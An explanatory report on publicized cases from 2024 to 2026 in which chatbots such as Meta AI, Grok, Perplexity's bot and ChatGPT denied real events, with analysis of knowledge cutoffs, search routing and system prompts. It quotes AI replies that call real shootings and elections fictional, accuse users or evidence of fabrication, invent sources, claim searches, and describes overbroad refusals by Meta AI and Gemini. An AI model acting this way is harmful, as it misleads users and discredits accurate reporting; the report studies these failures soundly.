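# When chatbots called real news fake: the publicized cases of 2024 to 2026, their causes and their fixes

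## What does it mean for a chatbot to call real news fake?

On January 3, 2026, hours after American forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas, *Wired* asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about the event. It replied, "That didn't happen." The exchange appears in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University for the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR).

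A chatbot, or AI assistant, such as ChatGPT is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical model of text that produces its reply one fragment of a word at a time. A growing number of people ask chatbots the questions they used to put to search engines, including some about the day's news. Between 2024 and 2026, several of the most widely used chatbots answered by saying that a real event had not happened. The events included a shooting, an election result, the choice of a new pope and the capture of Maduro. One chatbot was wrong about the current year. The chatbots often also attributed the user's belief to a hoax, a joke or forged evidence.

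A precursor came in February 2023, when a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but then insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was not yet out. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus, and it later told the user, "You have not been a good user." The programmer Willison (2023) reproduced the transcript at length in *Bing*.

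### How an assistant answers a question about the news

A company builds a language model by training it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. The company then freezes those numbers, so neither conversations nor new events change them. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anything that happens later is a post-cutoff event for that model.

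The cutoff is somewhat blurred because people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the training data contains comparatively little about the last weeks before the cutoff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, lists a "reliable" knowledge cutoff separately from the date its training data ends, although the specifications on its *Claude Fable 5* page give January 2026 for both.

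Every model is out of date on its first day because months pass between its training cutoff and its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, more than four months after its cutoff. The gap was longer for GPT-5, which OpenAI presented in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on August 7, 2025. Its training data ended on September 30, 2024, over ten months earlier, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. The gap keeps growing while people use the model. Anthropic plans to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 2027, when its data will be more than sixteen months old. Newer models also lack news from the autumn of 2026, since Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its whole current line and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026.

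A model also cannot tell the current date by itself. The company can supply it in a system prompt, which is text that its software places before every conversation and that can also include facts and instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, Anthropic uses system prompts to give Claude the current date in its web and mobile apps. Those prompts do not apply to the API, which outside developers use to build their own products on Claude.

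A system prompt can also fill a specific gap in a model's knowledge. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and restored it on July 1. The reliable knowledge of another model, Claude Opus 5, ends with May 2026, so the company described the episode in that model's system prompt. The prompt, published in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes the instruction that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened." This method works only for events that someone at the company thought to include.

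The model can get other current information through a web search tool. It writes a search request, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the text it finds to the conversation, and the model then replies with that text available. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after seeing the first results, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. When a search succeeds, the knowledge cutoff matters very little, since the answer can come from an article published that morning. Without a search, the model has only its training, the system prompt and whatever the user has typed or pasted.

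These products gained search in stages. OpenAI extended it to all logged-in ChatGPT users on December 16, 2024, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025, according to the updates to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. An ordinary user might therefore have had no search for much of 2024.

Even when an assistant has a search tool, it does not use it for every question, because live searches cost money and slow the reply. Sometimes the model decides whether to search, and sometimes a router does, which is software that chooses which model and tools handle a question. GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as to think hard. Companies do not disclose how routers weigh such signals or how they decide when to search, as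 the Tow Center's researchers complain in CJR. The software can misclassify a question about this morning's news as one about settled history, and then the assistant answers from memory.

### Why two people get different answers

Suppose two people ask the same AI, on the same afternoon, whether a minister has resigned. One uses the company's own app, which runs a search and answers correctly. The other uses a customer-service program that a developer built on the same model without turning on search, so the answer comes from training data that ends months before the resignation.

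Developers who use Anthropic's standard programming interface have to include the search tool in their requests, according to its *Web search tool* documentation. OpenAI also leaves it to developers to enable search, and even then the model may answer without searching. In a workplace account, an administrator may have turned search off. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes another variant, for some organizations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT uses stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. A copy saved before the event won't mention it.

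The same product name can also cover different models. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's Free and Go plans have run on GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, while the more expensive plans have run on GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In the GPT-5 system, a smaller "mini" version took over once a user reached a usage limit. This could change what the assistant knew, because GPT-5 Mini's training data ended on May 30, 2024, four months before GPT-5's. A user who reached the limit could in principle be switched to a model whose training data ended before an event of July 2024, even though the larger model's data extended past it. For safety reasons, Anthropic similarly sends some questions addressed to Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5 instead, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

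Finally, the same question can get different answers by chance, even when everything else is equal, because assistants usually pick each fragment of a reply at random from the likelier candidates. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these factors was at work because they do not see all the text the model received. Willison concluded from Claude's answer about its own context that Anthropic adds further blocks to the published prompt, including search guidelines, depending on which features are switched on in a session.

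On January 5, 2026, two days after the raid on Caracas, the Tow Center's researchers put *Wired*'s question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. They reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference must lie in the decision to search. They seem right about retraining, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT simply happened to search this time or OpenAI had adjusted something in the meantime. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about *Wired*'s test and thought that OpenAI had already patched the problem.

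### Four kinds of response

An assistant that doesn't know about a recent event can go wrong in several distinct ways. In a hypothetical case, a president named Ana Holt resigns on Monday, and the assistant's training data ended the previous winter. On Tuesday, a user pastes in a newspaper article about the resignation and asks what will happen next. The assistant does not run a search.

| Response | Definition | Invented example |
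|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | An answer that was true at the cutoff, given as if it were still true | "As president, Ana Holt will present the budget in the spring." |
| Refusal | Declining to answer, without saying whether the event happened | "I can't help with questions about current politics." |
| Denial | A statement that a real event did not happen | "President Holt has not resigned." |
| Accusation of fabrication | A denial that also explains the evidence away as a hoax, joke, forgery, rumor or hypothetical | "President Holt has not resigned, and the article you pasted appears to be a hoax." |

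The wording of the question somewhat affects which of these a user gets. "Who is the president?" makes a stale answer more likely, because nothing in the question conflicts with the training data. "Why did President Holt resign?" presupposes the news, so the reply has to accept that premise, leave it open or contradict it. One reply can also mix the kinds. When *Wired* asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, its question, the reply accurately described Maduro as president "as of late 2025," then attributed any claims to the contrary to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

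An accusation of fabrication is the worst of the four errors. A stale answer misinforms the user, but it doesn't dispute the newspaper article, and a user who notices the conflict can work out which is older. A plain denial contradicts the article without giving a reason to distrust it. A chatbot that alleges fabrication does give a reason. Because it doesn't know about the event, it claims that the user is joking or gullible, or that the newspaper has printed a forgery.

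Nothing in the training data supports such a statement. Take two hypotheses about Monday's article, that the resignation is real and that it is a hoax, and ask how well each predicts what the model has to go on, namely that no text in its training data mentions a resignation. Both predict it with near certainty, since the data ends in the winter in either case. In the terms of probability theory the likelihood ratio is

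P(no trace | real) / P(no trace | hoax) ≈ 1 / 1 = 1,

and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds exactly where they were. It would be different if the article claimed that Holt had resigned five years ago. A real resignation would then have left thousands of traces, the top of the fraction would be close to zero, and the silence of the data would be an excellent reason to suspect a hoax. An accusation of fabrication carries this perfectly good inference about old news over to new news, where it fails.

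A chatbot has reason to express doubt about improbable news. Foreign soldiers seldom capture presidents, false reports about presidents are common, and an assistant that confirmed whatever its users typed would spread many hoaxes. But when the model has no information from the period in question, it has no basis for stating flatly that the event did not happen, still less for explaining how the user came to believe it did. Refusing to answer is unhelpful, but it avoids both mistakes.

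Calling real news fake harms the user who was right. Marcus wrote that Perplexity had "wrongly blamed the user," and the Tow Center's researchers argued in CJR that such confident errors may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. If so, the user ends up trusting an accurate source less. The researchers were giving their opinion and did not measure how readers react.

### What counts as a case

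Social media has many screenshots of chatbots behaving strangely, and not all are credible. This report therefore counts an exchange as a case only if the news event was real, a transcript or screenshot preserves what the assistant wrote, and a named news outlet or researcher covered the exchange.

The record has to be made at the time of the exchange because nobody can reliably reproduce it later. As the Maduro example shows, the same question may get a correct answer within days. News coverage matters because anyone with a web browser can fake a screenshot. Coverage shows who is vouching for the claim and often prompts the company to respond, though it isn't proof by itself.

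The 2023 Bing conversation is a fair example of how such checking works. Willison asked whether the Reddit user who posted it had made it up. He was "pretty sure" that the screenshots were genuine, because they fitted other examples surfacing at the time and the user's earlier comments did not look like a prankster's. The journalist Pringle (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* that *Fortune* had shown the replies to Microsoft. In the printed statement, the company's spokesperson did not dispute them and said that Microsoft expected the system to make mistakes during its preview period.

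These conditions exclude cases where an assistant acknowledged an event but got the details wrong, or confirmed an event that never happened. They also select for famous events and for users whose complaints reached a journalist, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter the same behavior.

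## Why did Meta AI and Grok deny shootings that had been filmed?

### Meta AI and the attempt on Donald Trump

On July 13, 2024, a gunman fired at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. A bullet or bullet fragment struck Trump's ear. The gunman killed one spectator and wounded two others before the Secret Service killed him. Cameras recorded the shooting, and a photograph of Trump raising his fist moments later circulated widely.

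Over the next two weeks, people who had asked Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook Messenger and Meta's other apps, about the shooting posted screenshots of its replies. *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024), a case study from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes three X accounts that shared one such screenshot and alleged censorship, in posts that drew more than 175,000 views. In the screenshot, the assistant replies that it searched for news of Trump but "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt on him today." This is weak evidence, because DFRLab calls the exchange a "supposed conversation" and the reply is not quite a denial, since it would have been true if the user had asked on the day after the shooting.

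Two other exchanges with Meta AI, which users posted around July 28, are more telling. Cercone and Swann (2024) described them in the PolitiFact fact-check *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information?* In one, a user asked about the assassination attempt and Meta AI replied, "I can't assist with that," adding that it did not always have the latest information. The user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got details of its July 21 launch and its platform. In the other, a user asked why Meta AI gave so much information about Harris's campaign and so little about the attempt on Trump. It answered that "the Trump assassination attempt is a fictional event," whereas the campaign was "a real and ongoing event."

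A knowledge cutoff cannot explain this contrast. Harris entered the race eight days after the shooting, so an assistant that could describe her campaign had access to news from after the shooting, probably through a web search. Something in the product made it answer questions about the shooting differently.

*Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024), published on July 30, gave two reasons for the replies. Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, wrote that chatbots are unreliable on events that happen after their training, and that public discussion of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump had at first been full of confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that it never happened. To keep Meta AI from repeating such errors, "we programmed it to simply not answer questions about it after it happened." It was supposed to give a generic reply that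 it could not provide any information. Meta had since updated the responses, Kaplan wrote, "but we should have done this sooner."

Kaplan's post attributed the denials, unlike the refusals, to hallucinations and said they occurred "in a small number of cases." Hallucination is the industry's word for a false statement that a language model produces in the same fluent style as a true one. Kaplan described hallucinations as a problem for every company in the field and said that Meta was working to address them.

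The account of the block is believable, especially because it is an admission, and it closely fits the July 28 refusal. But the confusion of the first hours, which Kaplan gave as the reason for the block, had long passed by then, which is presumably why he conceded that the update came late. The term "hallucination" explains much less. It classifies the error without explaining how it arose, and Kaplan did not say how the block worked or why some questions got past it. The block may itself have contributed to the error. If it kept reports of the shooting from the model but not reports of Harris's campaign, a user who asked about the difference was asking the model to explain a gap that Meta had created. "One event is fictional" is a false but coherent answer. This is conjecture, and Meta has published nothing that would confirm it.

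Some commentators blamed the users' questions instead. On July 29 the *New York Post* reported that it had asked, "Was the Trump assassination fictional?" and that Meta AI had replied, "There was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump." Gizmodo's *Trump Supporters Say Big Tech Is Censoring News* called the question foolishly worded, because Trump survived and so wasn't assassinated. That would excuse a reply that there was no assassination, but Meta AI denied that there had been an attempt, which was false on any reading of the question.

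Gizmodo then asked whether the assassination attempt was real and got an accurate paragraph that named the gunman. Three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions on July 29 and 30 and also got summaries of the shooting. It is hard to know why these answers differed from the earlier ones. The wording may have mattered, but Meta told Gizmodo on July 29 that it was already putting a fix in place, so the product may have been changing during the tests.

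By then the replies had become part of a wider dispute. Meta had also put a fact-check label on the real photograph of Trump's raised fist. The label belonged on a doctored version, in which the Secret Service agents are smiling, but Meta's software also applied it to the nearly identical original. Meta apologized on July 29. The next morning Trump accused Facebook and Google of "another attempt at RIGGING THE ELECTION" and told supporters to go after both companies. Washington Examiner's *Trump rails against Big Tech censoring information about assassination attempt* quotes the post at length. The post cites the photograph and Google's search results but doesn't mention the chatbot, and Fortune (2024) also traced the post to complaints about the photograph. Some Trump supporters did link the dispute to Meta AI.

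Kaplan denied that either the label or the chatbot's replies were "the result of bias," but granted that they could leave people with that impression. The critics were right that Meta had deliberately kept its assistant from discussing the shooting, but they could not show a partisan motive. The experts whom Cercone and Swann interviewed did not believe there was one. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that favoring a candidate could bring a political backlash that would hurt the business. That argument relies on incentives and is not very strong on its own. PolitiFact's own tests provide better evidence, because one of the replies wrongly stated that Harris had not announced a run for president that year, an error unfavorable to the Democrats.

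Still, the episode shows a weakness of refusals that the hypothetical case of President Holt did not. Refusing is fairly harmless when an assistant declines to discuss any recent politics. But when it declines to discuss an attempt on one candidate's life and then describes the other candidate's platform, the refusal looks political, whatever the reason for it.

On August 14, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, also opened an investigation. The committee's announcement, *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024), quotes Meta AI's "no real assassination attempt" reply. Comer asked Meta for all its internal policies on how it designs, reviews and updates the chatbot. In January 2025, Meta had another emergency over its assistant's answers about the presidency.

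### Grok and the killing of Charlie Kirk

On September 10, 2025, a gunman shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in the neck during an event at Utah Valley University. Kirk died that day, and President Trump announced his death on Truth Social. Video of the shooting from several angles was online almost at once, and millions of people watched it, according to Fortune (2025).

Many people who saw the video on X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about it. Users can tag Grok beneath a post they doubt and usually get a public answer within seconds. Perplexity ran a similar account. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.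 *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a smaller gap, 57.9% against 59.3%, for the Grok-3 model on 188 posts. These averages tell us little about the first hours after a shooting. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that chatbot fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do.

Grok began giving false replies about Charlie Kirk soon after the video of his shooting appeared. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reproduces several from Wednesday. When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily," which reads like a reply to a different post, one about a comedy show. Another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck. Grok replied that this was "a meme video with edited effects" and "not a real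 event." When challenged again, it said the effects were for comedy and added, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever."

The video was authentic. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in detecting manipulated media, analyzed several of the circulating clips and found "no evidence of manipulation or tampering," according to *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an Agence France-Presse report on eNCA's site. Farid also saw some AI-generated videos online, so a general suspicion of shooting videos was not absurd that day, but Grok described editing that nobody had done.

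Users also confronted Grok with official statements. Primetimer's *Did Grok claim Charlie Kirk death was a hoax?* quotes a reply to someone who asked why the FBI would confirm the death if it had not happened. Grok answered, "No FBI involvement or cover-up; the 'shot' is fictional." In another reply, it called an announcement of the death apparently fake and said that searches of Trump's accounts and official sites showed no such post. Trump had posted one on Truth Social. Grok may have searched and missed it because it was not on X, or it may not have searched at all, since a language model can say it has searched when it hasn't. Primetimer is an entertainment site, but it credits Reuters for its account of how Grok dismissed the reports of the death.

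Grok later began to answer correctly. Futurism, writing on Thursday, September 11, quotes a reply saying that Kirk "has since been confirmed dead by official statements." But on Thursday morning Grok again replied incorrectly, "Charlie Kirk is alive and active as of today." It added that there were no credible reports of his death, that Fox, CNN and the *New York Times* "show no such event," and that it would update if new information emerged. Engadget found that by the same morning Grok's replies seemed to reflect that Kirk had been killed, though they still mentioned a "meme video" that Grok called unrelated.

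Grok's answers probably reversed twice overnight because there was no single view behind them. Grok composes each reply separately, from a different question, a different thread and possibly different search results, so a correct answer in one thread does not carry over to the next. It can tell one user that Kirk is dead and another, minutes later, that he is well.

The denials went beyond a few famous screenshots. In *AI fuels false claims after Charlie Kirk's death*, CBS News found a dozen instances of Grok saying, the day after the killing, that Kirk was alive. Other replies gave a false date for the assassination, called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax," or said that reports of the death "remain conflicting" after officials had confirmed it. The true total could be higher, and the rate is unknown because CBS did not report how many of Grok's replies its journalists examined.

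### A reply that contained the evidence against it

Most of these replies could come from missing information. The event was only hours old and happened after the model's training had ended, and a search may have failed or never run. One reply that Engadget describes is harder to explain this way. Grok acknowledged that several news organizations and the president had confirmed the death, yet in the same reply it used the word "meme" and suggested that this was "satirical commentary on reactions to political violence."

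Here the information had arrived. Unlike the silence of old training data in the Holt example, confirmation by several news organizations and the president is very strong evidence. For illustration, suppose that nine out of ten videos like this are jokes, and that such a set of sources would wrongly confirm the death in one joke out of 10,000. The odds that the death is real start at 1 to 9. After the confirmation they are

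(1 / 9) × 10,000 ≈ 1,100 to 1

in favor of a real death. Even a very suspicious reader ends up nearly certain. No later cutoff and no better search would have repaired Grok's reply, because the fault lay in what the model did with the facts it had.

Engadget quotes only fragments of this example, so Grok's reply might have meant that the death was real and that the particular post it was asked about was satire. The Thursday replies give this reading some support, because they also acknowledge the death while still referring to a separate "meme video." Even on that reading, there was no reason to think that a joke video existed alongside the real one, and the idea most likely came from Grok's own replies the day before.

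Grok may have kept calling the footage a meme because of the conversation it was replying to. When it answers in a thread, earlier messages may be part of the text it continues, and if one of them says "this is a meme," a reply that agrees is a natural continuation. Its training data may also have contributed, since xAI trains it partly on posts from X, where people do respond to terrible news with jokes. Another possible cause is its instructions. In May 2025 xAI published the system prompt for the feature that lets users tag Grok, and The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the sentence "You are extremely skeptical." Nobody has shown that the sentence was still there in September. If it was, it may have made Grok more likely to doubt official announcements, though consistent skepticism would have led it to doubt the meme theory first.

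Outside experts mostly said instead that chatbots echo whatever is on the web. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that a chatbot works from the likelihood of an event and might pick up on posts that question Kirk's death if there are enough of them. McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told Mashable in *Charlie Kirk's death shows limits of AI chatbots for breaking news* (2025) that after the attempt on Trump's life in 2024, chatbots would tell users they had no up-to-date information. By 2025 companies had connected them to live search, and they answered from whatever was online, including obscure websites and social media posts. Shortly before Kirk's death, a NewsGuard audit had found that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims at nearly twice the rate of a year earlier. NewsGuard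 named their growing readiness to answer everything as a key factor.

This explanation fits some of Grok's errors very well. A fake account posing as a local Fox station falsely named Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who lives in Toronto, as Kirk's killer, and Grok repeated it. The explanation fits the denials less well, because by Wednesday evening reports that Kirk was dead far outnumbered reports that he was alive. The history is also a bit too simple. Meta AI did refuse to discuss the Trump shooting in 2024, as Sadeghi describes, but it also called the shooting fictional.

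Grok also may not have been relaying what it had found, since its mentions of sources are poor evidence of what it had read. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes the reply about Mallinson, which attributes the false identification to "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News." None of the three had reported it. Grok's Thursday morning reply cited the supposed silence of the same outlets as evidence against the true story of Kirk's death.

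### Perplexity's bot and the companies' responses

Perplexity's account on X made similar mistakes. On September 11 it told a user that the original tweet seemed to contain misinformation, "as Charlie Kirk is still alive." According to Mashable, the bot had earlier said that Kirk was dead, and it reversed itself when the user asked how gun reform could have saved his life. CBS News reported that it also described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" in a since-deleted post.

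When a user showed the bot a White House statement on the death, it answered that the image "appears to be a fabricated White House graphic and quote," according to Primetimer. It said that neither the White House nor reliable outlets had confirmed the death, and advised treating the image as misinformation until authoritative sources verified it. But the image was the White House's confirmation, so the bot was rejecting the evidence it said was missing. If it could not verify the image, it should have called it unverified.

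A Perplexity spokesperson told CBS News that accuracy was central to its products but that "Perplexity never claims to be 100% accurate." In its statement to Mashable, the company said the bot's account "should not be confused with the Perplexity account." Another spokesperson said that the bot on X lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere, and Perplexity took the bot off X. This explanation is plausible, because an old version of a product can easily stay in service on another company's platform. But the bot carried Perplexity's name, and readers had no way of knowing they were getting an inferior version.

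X and xAI offered no explanation. Neither responded immediately to Engadget, and X did not respond to CBS News or NewsGuard. Grok's posts claiming that Kirk had survived were still up when Futurism published its article.

ChatGPT also denied the killing, in what looks like a much more ordinary failure. In *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers*, a column for the news agency JNS, Blum describes asking it for false stories that had spread after Kirk's murder. It supplied some, and when Blum asked if they were real, it replied that it had made them up because Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated." Blum told it that Kirk had been assassinated on September 10, and ChatGPT apologized and agreed that major outlets had widely reported it. A model that relied on old training data would produce this denial. The apology does not prove that ChatGPT then looked anything up, since Blum had just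 given it the fact and the date.

Grok again misdescribed real footage in December 2025, after a deadly shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A verified clip showed a bystander, Ahmed, confronting one of the attackers. Grok called it an old video of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it "may be staged," according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. It identified another scene from the attack as a cyclone, and corrected itself only after a user pressed it to look again. Misidentifying a clip is different from denying the shooting, but Grok's suggestions of staging also spread beyond its own replies. AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes an article that cited Grok's claim that a photograph of an injured man "appears staged or fake." This time xAI did answer a request for comment, writing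 to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, "Legacy Media Lies."

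## Which election results did chatbots deny?

### Meta AI and the two presidents

Three days after Donald Trump took office for the second time on January 20, 2025, Reuters asked Meta AI to name the president. It replied that "the current president of the United States is Joe Biden," then added that, according to the most recent information available, Trump "was sworn in as the president on January 20, 2025" (Paul, 2025, *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion*).

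The first half of the reply is out of date, since Biden had been president until that Monday. The reply isn't a denial, because the second half affirms the inauguration that made the first half false. The two halves probably came from different material. Most of the model's training data would have described Biden as the current president, while the inauguration may have come from a web search or from text that Meta had added to the conversation. A model writes its reply in order and doesn't go back to delete a sentence, so once this one had named Biden, it could only add the newer fact with a "however." The model may also have had no fresh information at all, since American law sets the date of an inauguration long in advance and any article written after the November election could name the person who would take the oath.

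Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that "everyone knows the President of the United States is Donald Trump" and that all generative AI systems sometimes return outdated results. Outdated results explain why the chatbot named Biden, but not the contradiction. CyberGuy's *Meta’s AI fumbles big on Biden and Trump* describes a re-creation of the exchange in which the answer changed when the question was repeated, and attributes the change to the AI learning from earlier interactions. Conversations do not retrain a model, so a simpler explanation is that the answer varied by chance or that the first reply, in the same conversation, influenced the second.

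The error set off a "SEV," short for "site event," Meta's procedure for urgent problems with its services, one unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Roberts did not comment on it. The same person said it was at least the third such emergency that week connected with the change of president. In one of the others, Meta appeared to be making some users follow the accounts of Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Melania Trump again after they had unfollowed them. The company was transferring the official White House accounts to the new administration, and its system had failed to log the requests to unfollow. In another, Instagram blocked some users' searches for #Democrat, while #Republican worked normally.

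The chatbot's error about who was president might have drawn less attention if many users had not been looking for signs that Meta now favored Trump. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just attended the inauguration, and the company had ended its American fact-checking program and promoted Joel Kaplan, who had explained the July 2024 replies, to chief global affairs officer. The hashtag and the forced follows looked like favoritism toward Trump, but the chatbot's error went against him, which makes a run of separate malfunctions more likely than a policy.

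### gpt-oss-20b and the 2024 election

In August 2025, an OpenAI model made a claim about Biden that had never been true, unlike Meta AI's answer, which had been correct a few days earlier. The Register's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president* quotes gpt-oss-20b as replying that "President Joe Biden won the 2024 United States presidential election." The reply also included the claims that the official vote counts and the Electoral College had confirmed the victory, and that Biden "remains the sitting president as of August 2025."

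OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of its gpt-oss models. Biden was then running for a second term. He withdrew in July, and Trump beat Kamala Harris in November. Outdated knowledge could explain a reply that Biden is president, but not that he won the 2024 election, because nobody had voted by the cutoff. The reply amounts to a denial of Trump's victory, supported by an invented vote count.

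The mention of August 2025 makes the error stranger. That date is fourteen months after the model's cutoff, so it must have come from the software or the user, or been a guess. The correct inference from the date was that the election was over and that the training data could not show who had won. Instead the model produced a familiar kind of news story, in which the candidate wins, officials count the votes and the Electoral College confirms the result. Biden was the obvious name for the winner because the training data presented him as the sitting president and expected Democratic nominee.

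In The Register's other attempts, gpt-oss-20b sometimes refused to answer and sometimes correctly warned that the election had taken place after its knowledge cutoff. At least once, it named a nonexistent candidate as the winner. Some attempts to correct it ended in a refusal.

The Register could not reproduce the problem on the larger model in the family, which has about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against about 20 billion in the smaller one. Both models' training data ended in June 2024, so it could not have included the winner. If the larger model really did behave better, it was better at detecting when a question went beyond its training data. The difference could also be partly luck, because the smaller model's replies varied so much from one attempt to the next.

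Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside OpenAI's control. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that they can run on a personal computer, or on a phone for the smaller one. A downloaded copy has no web search unless its user connects one, and OpenAI cannot add the winner's name to its system prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude.

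But web search helps only if the model uses it. In *Why ChatGPT 4o trying to convince me wrong facts?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT kept answering for several messages that Biden was president and that the elections would take place in November 2025. It changed its answer only when the user told it to check the internet. This report doesn't count the complaint as a case because it is anonymous and has no transcript, but two writers later described much the same experience in more detail.

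### ChatGPT and the mayor of New York

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Eric Adams as mayor of New York on January 1, 2026. In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, the writer Abe Gurko (2026) recounts that on April 22, ChatGPT was helping to edit an article that mentioned Mayor Mamdani when it objected that "the current mayor of New York City is Eric Adams." Gurko replied that Mamdani had been in office for more than a hundred days. ChatGPT repeated that this was wrong and, by Gurko's account, suggested that Gurko was confused and should check the sources.

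ChatGPT first gave an outdated answer, then denied the fact as soon as the user contradicted it. It eventually conceded. Gurko then turned the exchange into an article, edited it with Claude and showed the result to ChatGPT, which denied the fact again. "You cannot publish this as written," it warned, claiming that the whole argument rested on a false premise. A reader who tried the same thing commented that ChatGPT named Adams at first and corrected itself when told to search for the latest information.

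Gurko quotes only a few lines of the argument. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post from the same month on the blog In That Howling Infinite, gives a much longer record and reprints Gurko's piece, which it identifies as a *Times of Israel* blog of April 28. The blogger had already spent many messages trying to convince ChatGPT that Maduro had been captured when the conversation turned to Mamdani. ChatGPT answered that Mamdani was a member of the New York State Assembly and that Adams was mayor. It said that if the blogger had seen Mamdani described as mayor, the description might be satirical or hypothetical, or else "another case of mislabelled or synthetic content." This last explanation is an accusation of fabrication. The word "another" refers to the articles about Maduro, which ChatGPT had dismissed as fakes earlier in the conversation, and it now treated those dismissals as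 a reason to distrust the news about Mamdani.

The blogger then pasted in Gurko's article. ChatGPT replied that Gurko was "very likely wrong on the core fact" and claimed that even Claude had flagged the same mistake. But the warning at the end of the article came from ChatGPT, which mistook its own earlier error for a second opinion from Claude.

ChatGPT's main argument was that a Mayor Mamdani would be "one of the most visible political facts on the planet," reported everywhere and easy to confirm. This is true, and would be a strong argument from someone who had searched the news and found nothing, but nothing in the transcript indicates that ChatGPT searched for Mamdani. It offered to "sanity-check" the claim but didn't. It apparently relied on the absence of such reports from its training data, as in the Holt example.

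On May 22, the blogger asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind. It said yes, and that it had stated the denial "too categorically." A message later it partly retracted this, saying that it had overcorrected and had no evidence for reversing its position. Almost five months into Mamdani's term, it had gone from denying that he was mayor to declining to say whether he was. The apology was no better informed than the denial, and a search would have been more useful than either.

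All this is one user's account, published by that user, who does not say which version of ChatGPT was running or whether search was on. Neither writer was reporting for a news organization, although Gurko's piece appeared on a newspaper's site. The evidence is therefore weaker than in the cases that Reuters and The Register tested themselves. Still, the two accounts and the reader's comment describe the same error, including the name of the previous mayor, and this agreement matters more than the exact phrases. They are also consistent with a model answering from old data.

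The same blogger describes an argument with ChatGPT over Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister of Japan in October 2025. About a month before the dispute over Maduro, the blogger asked whether Takaichi's government was about to bar visitors with Israeli passports, as Facebook memes claimed. ChatGPT said that the story was false and that Takaichi was not prime minister. According to the blog, ChatGPT took a month to acknowledge that she was. The post only summarizes this exchange, so it is weaker evidence than the transcript about Mamdani. It does suggest that a user who asks a chatbot to check a rumor may also be told that true facts related to it are false.

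### Gemini's refusals

Google's chatbot, Gemini, by contrast, would not discuss elections at all for a long time. The company announced limits on election questions in December 2023 and widened them in March 2024 "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The limits also blocked prompts that had nothing to do with disputed results, such as "who is Donald Trump" and "tell me about President Biden."

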